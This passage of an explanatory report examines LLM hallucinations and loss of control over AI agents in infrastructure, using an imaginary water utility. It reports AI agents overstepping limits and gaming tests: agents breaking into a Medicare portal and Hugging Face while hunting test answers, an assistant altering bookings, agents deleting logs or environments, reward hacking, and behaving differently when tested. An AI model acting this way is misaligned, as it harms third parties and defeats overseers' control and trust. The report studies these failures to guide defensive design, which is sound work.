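Hallucinations also have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" instead of one, perhaps because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps, counted correctly. Models also repeat errors from their training data.

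### Why guessing survives later training

After this first stage, developers train the model further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that persist on the tests developers use to measure progress. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

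"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a required confidence, t, and award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 95%, it would average half a point and should answer.

The theory does not prove that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. This is consistent with the inequality because such a program has a large δ. Later training can also increase δ by making a model less well calibrated, as OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 show. The bound therefore applies to the raw model and not necessarily to the finished product that a utility buys.

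*Innovation* (2026) points to a weakness in the 2024 theory on which this one builds. That theory has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from false ones, but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. It predicts more hallucinations if the text contains errors. It also acknowledges that its definition of an error excludes any context outside the question. This is a serious gap in a waterworks, because a dose may be right for one filter and dangerous for another, and the technician may not have named the filter.

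The argument about grading has less support than the theorem. The paper shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under common scoring rules, but it reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucinations.

### Hallucinations and false alarms

A false alarm from a predictive model differs from a hallucination. A leak-detection model raises a false alarm when it misclassifies a real pressure reading, while an LLM hallucinates when it produces unsupported content, such as an invented dose or page reference. CISA lists the two faults separately, but an article in The Hacker News by a security vendor's employee counts both missed attacks and false alarms in threat detection as hallucinations.

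The two faults need different remedies. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which a predictive model triggers an alarm, and can measure how many real leaks they will miss as a result. An LLM's answer normally comes without a score, so staff have to check its content against a manual, a drawing or a calculation. An LLM that sorts alarms can produce both faults at once, for example by classing a healthy pump as faulty and then citing a maintenance record that does not exist.

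### From a false sentence to the equipment

A false answer causes damage only when a person or program acts on it. Suppose a technician at the imaginary utility asks how far to open the valve that controls pressure in the old town. The LLM assistant answers 65%, a figure that appears in no document. The supervisory software accepts it because it is within the permitted range. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes the technician less likely to look the figure up. The technician opens the valve to 65%, the pressure rises overnight, and the weakest pipe bursts.

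A summary can be wrong even when the model has the correct text in front of it. A shift leader asks the model to summarize a fourteen-step procedure for returning a filter to service. The summary swaps two steps, so the staff open the outlet before flushing the filter, and cloudy water reaches the storage tank. Comparing the summary with the original would expose the error, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original.

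Errors in controller code can stay hidden for longer. For example, an engineer might ask an LLM for a program that stops a pump when the water in a tank falls below half a metre. If the code compares the level in centimetres with a limit of 0.5, the pump runs normally until the tank is almost empty, and then it runs dry. The error stays in the controller even if the utility has stopped using the LLM by then.

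Low error rates add up. Suppose staff at a utility ask 200 questions a day, 1% of the answers are false, and staff catch 90% of the false ones. They would then miss about 73 false answers a year (200 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 365). Most will do no harm, but if one in 50 concerns a setting on live equipment, the utility can expect one or two such errors a year.

Halving the model's error rate would halve the number of uncaught errors, and so would raising the share that staff catch from 90% to 95%. But the two rates may not be independent. If better models mainly make fewer obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder for staff to spot. With an error rate of 0.5% and only half the errors caught, the utility would have about 183 uncaught errors a year, more than twice as many as before.

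Even an obvious error can reach the public. In January 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map with towns that do not exist. The Washington Post article *‘Whata Bod’* (Mellen, 2026) reports that "Orangeotild" had a 10% chance of high winds and "Whata Bod" would escape the stronger gusts. A spokeswoman confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map, and described the fault as "illegible city names". The office posted the forecast on a Saturday and deleted it on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it.

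The AI had drawn the map, and Mellen reports no error in the wind forecast itself. OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public incident register, claims that the map misinformed the public and eroded trust. The experts Mellen interviewed were more cautious, expressing a fear for public trust. The incident is good evidence that a public agency can publish a hallucination without noticing it, but not that a hallucination has damaged equipment. Comparing the place names with an official list would have caught the mistake.

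### How often current models hallucinate

"Hallucination rate" means different things in different tests, so a published rate is only useful together with its definition. AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted test from the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it does not answer correctly.

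Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right, gave wrong answers to about 37 and declined to answer 6. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. A post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes the same test and gives June 2026 rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. These large differences suggest that a model's tendency to decline depends heavily on how developers train it, which fits the argument about grading.

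A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declines almost every question it doesn't get right. The rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, so Artificial Analysis also publishes an index from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%. If the index is simply the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, that model still answers about 24% of all the questions wrongly.

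*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower rate for an unreleased Google model on a newer version of the test. It is supposedly the lowest rate of any model that gets at least 45% of the questions right. This would be a large improvement, but the figure comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation.

HalluHard, a test from February 2026, measures hallucinations in conversations. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. An answer fails if it cites a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Newer models have since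 replaced both.

None of these rates applies directly to the example of 200 questions a day, because the tests use deliberately hard questions and a utility's staff also ask easy ones. An operator has to measure the rate on its own questions. Still, the assumed 1% looks optimistic for questions about rare technical details.

### Tests on power-system tasks

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had 94 specialists write and review questions from 35 areas of the power sector. EPRI's slides, *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), give results for four models, with harder questions counting for more. The models scored between 84% and 88% on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, even with web search, GPT-5 scored 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63% and Grok 4 52%.

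Technicians don't ask multiple-choice questions, so models' scores on open-ended questions are the better guide. On expert-level open-ended questions, the best models scored only about 46% to 71%, according to EPRI (2026). These scores measure accuracy rather than hallucination, because a wrong answer doesn't always contain an invented fact.

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten LLMs on 200 power-system questions, without calculators, documents or other tools. Two of the researchers graded every answer without knowing which model had produced it, and their grades agreed almost 98% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers.

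| Task | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating electrical quantities or the best decision | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Identifying how parts of a network connect | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Finding violations of operating limits | 21.8% | 62.5% |
| Judging whether a premise is false | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Judging whether there is enough information to answer | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| All tasks | 39.4% | 73.5% |

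GPT-5.4 was the best of the ten models. The average includes several small models that a utility would be unlikely to choose for this work, and the researchers made the questions hard on purpose. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. They also counted ordinary miscalculations as "hallucination-related" failures. Even so, finding violated limits is close to what control room operators would want from an assistant, and the best model failed on more than a third of those questions.

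One question gave the voltage levels at the two ends of a power line and asked which way the power flows. The levels alone do not determine the direction, so the right response is to say that information is missing. The ten models together handled only 41% of such unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 78% of the answerable ones in the same group. Chowdhury and colleagues had not told the models that they could decline to answer, and staff in a hurry probably would not tell them either.

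Both tests concern electricity, so their scores may not apply to water treatment or controller code, where the facts and the available checks differ.

### What retrieval, abstention and automatic checks achieve

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the LLM the relevant passages along with the question. The benefit depends on the collection. When EPRI let models search the web while answering its multiple-choice questions, their scores rose by zero to four percentage points. Chowdhury and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.4 verified data on how the networks in their questions were connected. Its score on those questions rose from 28 to 39 out of 40, and none of its correct answers became wrong. These results favour giving a utility's LLM a small set of current, approved manuals over letting it search the open web.

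Retrieval works better against invented sources than against invented content. On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed the reference check from 38.6% to 7%, according to The Decoder. But 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited, down from 83.9%. An employee who only confirms that the cited page exists will miss these unsupported claims. Kalai and colleagues add that the usual grading in training still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

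A model that abstains more often gives fewer false answers but leaves more questions unanswered. If GPT-5.5 kept its 57 right answers out of 100 but had the 36% hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.7, it would give about 15 wrong answers instead of 37 and decline about 28 questions instead of 6. In practice, it would probably lose some right answers too. Abstaining is clearly better than giving a wrong chlorine dose, because a technician who gets no answer opens the manual. Developers could use signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is right, which were found in earlier research cited by Kalai and colleagues.

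Automatic checks compare the LLM's output with something more reliable. Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to find the best sites for small generators on a local network. On its own, it found the best arrangement in 8 of 40 cases. They then connected it to a power-flow solver, a conventional program that calculates voltages, currents and losses. The model succeeded in 17 cases when it could submit ten proposals at once, and in 28 when it submitted two at a time and saw the results before the next round.

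The LLM accounts for only part of this result. A simple rule of thumb, used with the same solver but no LLM, found the best arrangement in 22 cases. It took a fraction of a second, while the five-round LLM version typically took more than seven minutes. When the rule did not find the best arrangement, however, its solutions were on average 21.8% worse than the best possible, compared with 2.9% for the LLM with five rounds.

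The solver also tested each proposal against the network's limits, which matters more for safety. The final choice came only from arrangements that passed, so a poor suggestion from the LLM would mainly waste energy. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in an agent that assesses requests to connect new equipment to the grid. A "violation inspector" ties each decision to simulation results, and another check looks for numbers in the answer that the simulations did not produce.

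Such checks need a trusted calculation or record to compare the output with. A solver can provide one for power flow, but no solver can detect whether a summary has left out a warning. A second LLM could compare the summary with the original, though it may make the same errors as the first. Where one agent passes its output to another, the check has to come before the handover, or any false figure becomes part of the next agent's input.

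### The dispute over safety decisions

CISA and its partner agencies concluded in December 2025 that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their reasons were that LLMs hallucinate and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They added that AI may not meet infrastructure's strict safety standards. The guidance cites no error rates and does not specify how reliable an LLM would have to be.

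Every test described here contradicts the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Decoder, that LLMs no longer hallucinate. A stronger reason for optimism is that models are improving. On the questions of Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 61% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 73.5%, and giving GPT-5.4 verified data brought it close to a perfect score on one task. EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* suggests that the largest gains may come from combining general models with a utility's own data, tools and guardrails. Engineers make mistakes too, and a tired one may do worse than a well-checked LLM, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not give their questions to engineers, so their results cannot be used to compare the two.

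The two sides are closer than they seem. In the best-performing designs, the LLM only proposes an action, and a conventional program with known limits makes the safety decision by accepting or rejecting it. CISA's sentence does not rule this out. The two sides disagree about decisions for which no such program exists or there is no time to run one, and here CISA has the better case for now. The EPRI Journal similarly advises utilities to start with tasks where errors are easy to detect and do little damage, such as drafting and summarising, and to have experts review anything that affects safety.

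Better models could change this, but small tests cannot show that they have. If a system answers n representative questions without error, its error rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a system with a perfect score on 200 questions could have an error rate of 1.5%. To show that an LLM makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions, an operator would need about 30,000 realistic test cases without a failure, and would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

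## How people lose control of AI agents

An AI agent can turn the output of its LLM directly into commands, so a hallucinated valve setting can do damage without anyone entering it into the control system. People can also lose control of an agent when there is no hallucination or attacker and every tool works properly.

### The agent's cycle

Staff at the imaginary water utility told their agent to cut the electricity bill, and chose to measure success by the monthly cost of power. The agent's LLM reads the tank levels, demand forecast and power prices, and writes a plan, such as filling the tanks between 1 and 4 a.m. The program around the LLM turns the first item of the plan into a command to the pump scheduler, one of the agent's tools. The pumps start later than usual, and the tanks drain a little further. The LLM then receives the new readings and a record of what the agent has done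 so far, and chooses the next step.

Once staff have set the agent's goal, the cycle can run without them. It repeats until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. Some agents also start by themselves when a set condition occurs, such as a fall in the price of power. In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies call these conditions triggers.

### Where control fails

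An agent can meet its goal in a way nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent that has to maximise uptime disables security updates because each one requires a restart. Uptime improves, but the system becomes easier to attack. The owners wanted the system to be both available and secure, but they measured only availability.

In Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes altered the booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of ASD's ACSC, cited this as an example of specification gaming. The user got what they had asked for, but the assistant harmed someone who had no dealings with it.

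Training can strengthen this tendency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package but found a way to copy the original into its answer, and received a high reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a reward that depends only on the result also reinforces improper ways of getting it. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more frequent during a training run for the model that later played the main part in breaking into another company's systems.

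An agent with too much access can do more harm when it plans badly. An agent that can only read pump data can't stop a pump, however poor its plan. Organisations often grant more access than the task needs, as when they let a calendar assistant read everybody's meetings. They may also check permissions only when the agent starts, although its work changes later. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs security patches and has permission to change files across all company devices. An employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. It deletes the logs, though the employee wasn't allowed to delete them. Outside attackers can also exploit excess access through prompt injection or stolen credentials.

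Agents act faster, or more often, than people can review. Any agents they create may use tools that the organisation does not monitor. Keeping a complete record only partly solves these problems. ASD's ACSC warns that the logs can become so large and repetitive that it is hard to find the entry that matters.

Finally, some effects are permanent. The gym assistant could not put the other customer back on the waiting list. At a waterworks, staff can restore an old pump schedule in seconds, but they can't recover the water that the town used while the pumps were off.

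### How small error rates add up

An agent with a low error rate per step can still fail often on tasks with many steps. If the steps are independent and each is acceptable with probability p, all n steps are acceptable with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Steps in the task | All acceptable at 99% per step | All acceptable at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
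| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

If the utility's agent carried out one 20-step task every night and each step had a 99% chance of being acceptable, about 66 nights a year would include at least one unacceptable step. The agent would need a rate of about 99.95% per step to complete all 20 steps acceptably on 99% of nights.

Real steps are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood the goal may get most of its steps wrong on one night and none on the next. Bad nights would then be rarer than the formula predicts, but worse. The formula also ignores that an agent may correct its own mistake after seeing an unexpected reading, and that many unacceptable steps do no damage. The 82% therefore illustrates how quickly small error rates add up, but should not be used to predict accidents.

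### The time available to intervene

People can prevent harm only if they are quick enough:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Both periods start with the agent's harmful action. The time to harm ends when the harm becomes unavoidable, which can be hours before anyone feels it.

Suppose the agent switches off the utility's pumps at midnight, when the tanks hold 3,000 cubic metres. The town uses 500 cubic metres an hour at night and 2,500 an hour between 6 and 10 a.m. The pumps can deliver at most 1,500 an hour. During the morning peak, the tanks have to supply the other 1,000 an hour for four hours, so they must hold 4,000 cubic metres at 6 a.m. If the staff restart the pumps t hours after midnight, the tanks will hold

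3,000 − 500t + 1,000 × (6 − t) = 9,000 − 1,500t

at 6 a.m. This reaches 4,000 only if t is at most 3⅓ hours, so the staff have until 3.20 a.m. If they restart the pumps at 5 a.m., the tanks will still run empty at 7.30.

A low-level alarm set at 1,000 cubic metres would sound at 4 a.m., 40 minutes too late. Set at 2,000, it would sound at 2 a.m. and leave 80 minutes to find the cause and restart the pumps. The utility can regain control by setting the alarm at a higher level, without changing the agent. Someone has to do this calculation beforehand and repeat it whenever the agent gets access to more equipment.

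Understanding why an AI agent acted may be the slowest part of regaining control. Staff would see a valid command from an authorised account, much like one from a colleague. The reason for it would be somewhere in the agent's records, or perhaps spread across the records of several agents. Repeating the request might not reveal the reason, since the same request can lead to different actions. Staff can save time by restoring a safe condition first and investigating afterwards, provided they have the authority to overrule the agent and know how to run the pumps themselves.

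In some systems, people can't react fast enough to stop an AI agent from causing harm. Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. He wants designers to include manual overrides and independent monitoring so that people can overrule the machine despite its speed. His column is an opinion piece without measurements, but comparing reaction times supports his argument. If an agent's command could disrupt a power grid within seconds, an employee who needs a minute to read the alarm cannot prevent the disruption. Preventing it requires conventional automatic protection or a rule that keeps the agent from issuing such commands.

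### Approving each action or supervising from a distance

An operator can require a person to approve every action before the agent carries it out. This removes the time pressure, because the agent has to wait, but it creates a lot of work. If the utility's agents propose 600 actions in an eight-hour shift, one employee who does nothing else has 48 seconds to review each action.

Automation bias makes this worse. If 1% of the proposals are unacceptable, the employee will see 594 good ones and six bad ones, and each good one seems to make checking the next a little less necessary. An employee who catches 90% of the bad proposals lets through about three every five shifts, while one who has started to approve by habit and catches only half lets through three every shift. The records would look the same in both cases because they show only that a person approved each action.

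The agent's wording can also affect whether an employee approves a proposal. An employee may be more likely to accept "postpone pumping to save €400" than "let the tanks fall below half before the morning peak", though both may describe the same action. If the screen displays only the agent's own account, the employee can only check whether it sounds plausible, and LLMs are good at writing plausible accounts. Tank levels taken directly from the sensors would give the employee something independent to compare with the agent's account.

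The alternative is for one person to watch several agents on a summary screen and step in when something looks wrong. This needs far fewer staff, but the agents act before anybody has looked, so control depends on the supervisor noticing and understanding problems quickly. The supervisor also knows less about each task than somebody who has approved its earlier steps. Automation bias takes another form here, as the supervisor assumes that all is well because no agent has reported a problem.

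Most operators will probably need a mixture of human review and automated checks. If only 15 of the 600 actions affect live equipment, an employee could review those in 75 minutes, at five minutes each, and software could check the other 585 against fixed limits. This depends on picking the right 15, and ASD's ACSC advises that the system's designers or operators make that choice, never the agent.

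Whichever method an operator chooses, the staff gradually lose manual skill. Suppose each shift leader at the utility used to balance the tanks by hand 60 times a year. If an agent takes over 95% of these occasions, three a year remain. Those three will be harder than average, because the agent hands over control when a main has burst or the sensors disagree. Improving the agent doesn't solve the problem. If it handled 99% of the occasions, each shift leader would balance the tanks by hand less than once a year, and new employees might face their first emergency without ever having done it.

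Skill loss also weakens supervision during normal operation. Someone who no longer has a feel for how fast the tanks drain is less likely to notice that a plan is dangerous. The utility could maintain the skill by running one shift in ten by hand, which would give each shift leader about six manual shifts a year, most of them routine. Simulated emergencies could provide practice with difficult situations. Both measures reduce the savings that justified the agent, so they are easy to cut when everything is going well.

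### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to obtain non-public data from one health agency, it gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

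The direct damage was small. According to OpenAI's notification, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held combined statistics and no individual patient records.

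The delay is more worrying, because an agent causing damage would have had almost three months to do it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email a day later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

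Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. In November, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how much the portal was at fault.

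### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. From 10 July, agents used Hugging Face users' credentials they had found online, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

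The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July.

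The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to each other, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because a published description of the test said that the method counted as well. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the later intrusions did not raise their scores.

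Wrong beliefs of this kind make agents' behavior hard to predict. An engineer who knew the real scoring rule would have expected the agents to stop once they had the answer. The agents also had no approved way to give up on an impossible task. A utility could create the same pressure by telling an agent to keep costs below a limit that it cannot meet in a hot summer.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. A service failure on 4 July led to a security response and repairs, and the tests then resumed. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service.

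### The Amazon cloud interruption, December 2025

In the third case, a company's own engineers were using an agent in their everyday work. The Financial Times reported that they had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed, according to the radio station WIXX's account of the report. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the interruption in one mainland China region in mid-December 2025.

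Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business.

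Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more about the cause of the December incident than about what happened. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, which does not rule out that an AI tool was involved. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

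Neither account is conclusive, because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon has an interest in protecting a product it sells. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but neither side offers evidence on whether an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon responded in part by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which would be sensible under either explanation.

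### What the incidents affected

All three incidents involved systems in use. The Medicare portal comes closest to critical infrastructure because it belongs to a public health agency, but the agent reached statistics and program files rather than anything patients depend on for treatment. Hugging Face is a commercial platform. Many infrastructure operators rely on cloud services like Amazon's, but the December interruption did not affect computing, storage or databases. None of the three incidents involved operational technology (OT), so they show how control fails but provide little evidence of how often an agent would damage a pump or a power line.

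Unlike the utility, Services Australia and Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that entered their systems. OpenAI lost control of the agents, and other organisations bore the consequences. An operator that uses no agents therefore still needs protection against other organisations' agents, although it can't change their goals or switch them off.

### Runaway agents or negligent engineering

Several experts consider talk of rogue AI misleading. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and calls the security of the test environment extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, regards the Hugging Face breach as negligence. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the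 Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The alert of 27 June is the best evidence for this view, since staff had two weeks to stop the test before the breach.

The other reading is that the agents' behaviour was also a cause. OpenAI says that they took "dangerous actions that no human directed". While working, one agent described the access to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. The agents also regained internet access on the day of the repair, which suggests that ordinary maintenance could not contain many persistent agents. According to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as of security.

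An AI agent can do serious damage without intending to, even while working on a test question. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The two readings are compatible, since negligence is one way people become unable to foresee or stop an agent's actions, but they lead to different expectations. If poor engineering explains everything, known security measures will be enough when properly applied. If the agents' persistence and skill matter too, measures that are adequate today may fail against next year's models. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models under test broke into real systems. A single careless team is therefore an unlikely explanation, but generally weak test environments across the industry could still explain the break-ins.

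Negligence is clearly the better explanation for the Amazon case, because a narrower permission would have prevented the interruption whatever the agent planned. The Hugging Face case needs both explanations. Blaming negligence should not reassure a water utility much. OpenAI employs specialists in AI and security and still misjudged an alert about its own agents, so a utility with a small IT department can't expect to do better.

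More extreme fears concern agents that nobody can switch off. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gulf News that an agent could move to computers that its developer does not control. John Thickstun of Cornell University called such fears unrealistic for now, because the most capable models need huge data centres. None of the three incidents required such an escape, and an operator can lose control of an agent that stays where it was installed.

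### How far the controls help

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. It limits what an agent can do even when nobody is watching. ASD's ACSC recommends giving an agent temporary credentials for important actions and withdrawing them when the job is finished. Agents should also be unable to change their own permissions or write to their own logs. Least privilege would probably have prevented the Amazon interruption. But withholding authorisation does not by itself block access. OpenAI had not authorised its agents to enter Medicare's or Hugging Face's systems, and they entered anyway.

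Even with perfectly enforced permissions, the utility's agent could still empty the tanks, because it needs access to the pump schedule and that access alone is enough. The utility would also have to limit the effects of the agent's changes, for instance with a conventional controller that blocks commands to stop the pumps when the tanks hold less than a set amount. This minimum should vary with the time of day, since 3,000 cubic metres may be plenty in the afternoon but too little at midnight.

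People can correct an agent's mistakes more easily if its actions are reversible. ASD's ACSC advises keeping earlier versions of a system so that staff can return to one that worked. This works for settings and software, but much less well for physical effects. If staff restore the old pump schedule at 5 a.m., the tanks still won't be full by 6. Stolen data can't be taken back either, because whoever has read it can keep a copy. When an action can't be reversed, a delay can give staff time to stop it. If the agent's changes to the pump schedule took effect only after 30 minutes, staff could cancel a bad one without having to repair anything.

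Having people approve consequential steps is the best use of their limited attention, but a series of small steps that need no approval can also have a large effect. Suppose the utility requires approval for any change that lowers the tanks' overnight minimum by more than five percentage points. An agent that lowers it by two points every night never needs approval, and after ten nights the minimum is 20 points lower. The rule should therefore apply to the total change over a period as well as to each step. ASD's ACSC suggests classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would help only if somebody also adds up the effects of those actions.

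A stop function is indispensable, but it only prevents further actions and doesn't undo earlier ones. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be dangerous, for example if it has closed one valve and not yet opened another. The stop function therefore has to bring the equipment into a known safe condition, and staff need a fallback for running the equipment afterwards. The stop function must also reach any other agents that the first one has created. If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, the safest switch is one at the utility's own boundary that cuts the agent's connection to the equipment, because it depends on neither the vendor nor the agent.

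Operators should test these controls before relying on them, but a successful test is weaker evidence than it seems, because some agents behave differently when tested. ASD's ACSC recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it again after failures. The utility could start with a summer trial in which the agent only proposes schedules and a shift leader enters them. The trial would show how often staff reject the agent's proposals, and when.

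ASD's ACSC and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This looks right for infrastructure in late 2025 and 2026. Giving an agent control of pumps brings modest savings but could cut off a town's water supply, and the agencies say that methods for testing agents are still immature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it carries less risk than handing it to an agent.

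It is hard to decide what counts as low-risk. Booking a gym class and researching public medical spending both seem harmless, but in both cases the harm came from what the agent could reach. An operator that judged the agents by their tasks would have approved both. Operators should instead assess what an agent could do with every tool and connection it has, including those its task does not require. ASD's ACSC similarly asks for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities by itself.

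An agent that drafts maintenance reports from a copy of the data historian, with no route back to the equipment and no open internet connection, would pass this test. It might fail if it were also allowed to send work orders, because crews would act on them. In advice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate allows for agents in more demanding roles, provided that people oversee actions affecting operational systems and approve the riskier ones. That is a reasonable next step for an operator that has measured how long its staff take to notice, understand and correct a bad action, and knows how much time the equipment allows for this.

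## How AI gives attackers new ways in

If an AI agent can empty a town's tanks by mistake, an attacker who finds a way to steer it can make it do the same. Simpler AI systems carry a similar risk because each one adds data, files, connections and accounts that an attacker can try to use.

### The entry points of a maintenance assistant

Suppose the imaginary water utility buys a maintenance assistant. Its predictive model uses pump readings to estimate which pumps will fail within 30 days. Its LLM drafts work orders and answers technicians' questions using manuals and old repair reports. Even without the assistant, attackers could target the utility, for example through employees' email accounts or the remote connection that the pump supplier uses for servicing. The table shows what changes when the utility adds the assistant. The physical results in the table are hypothetical.

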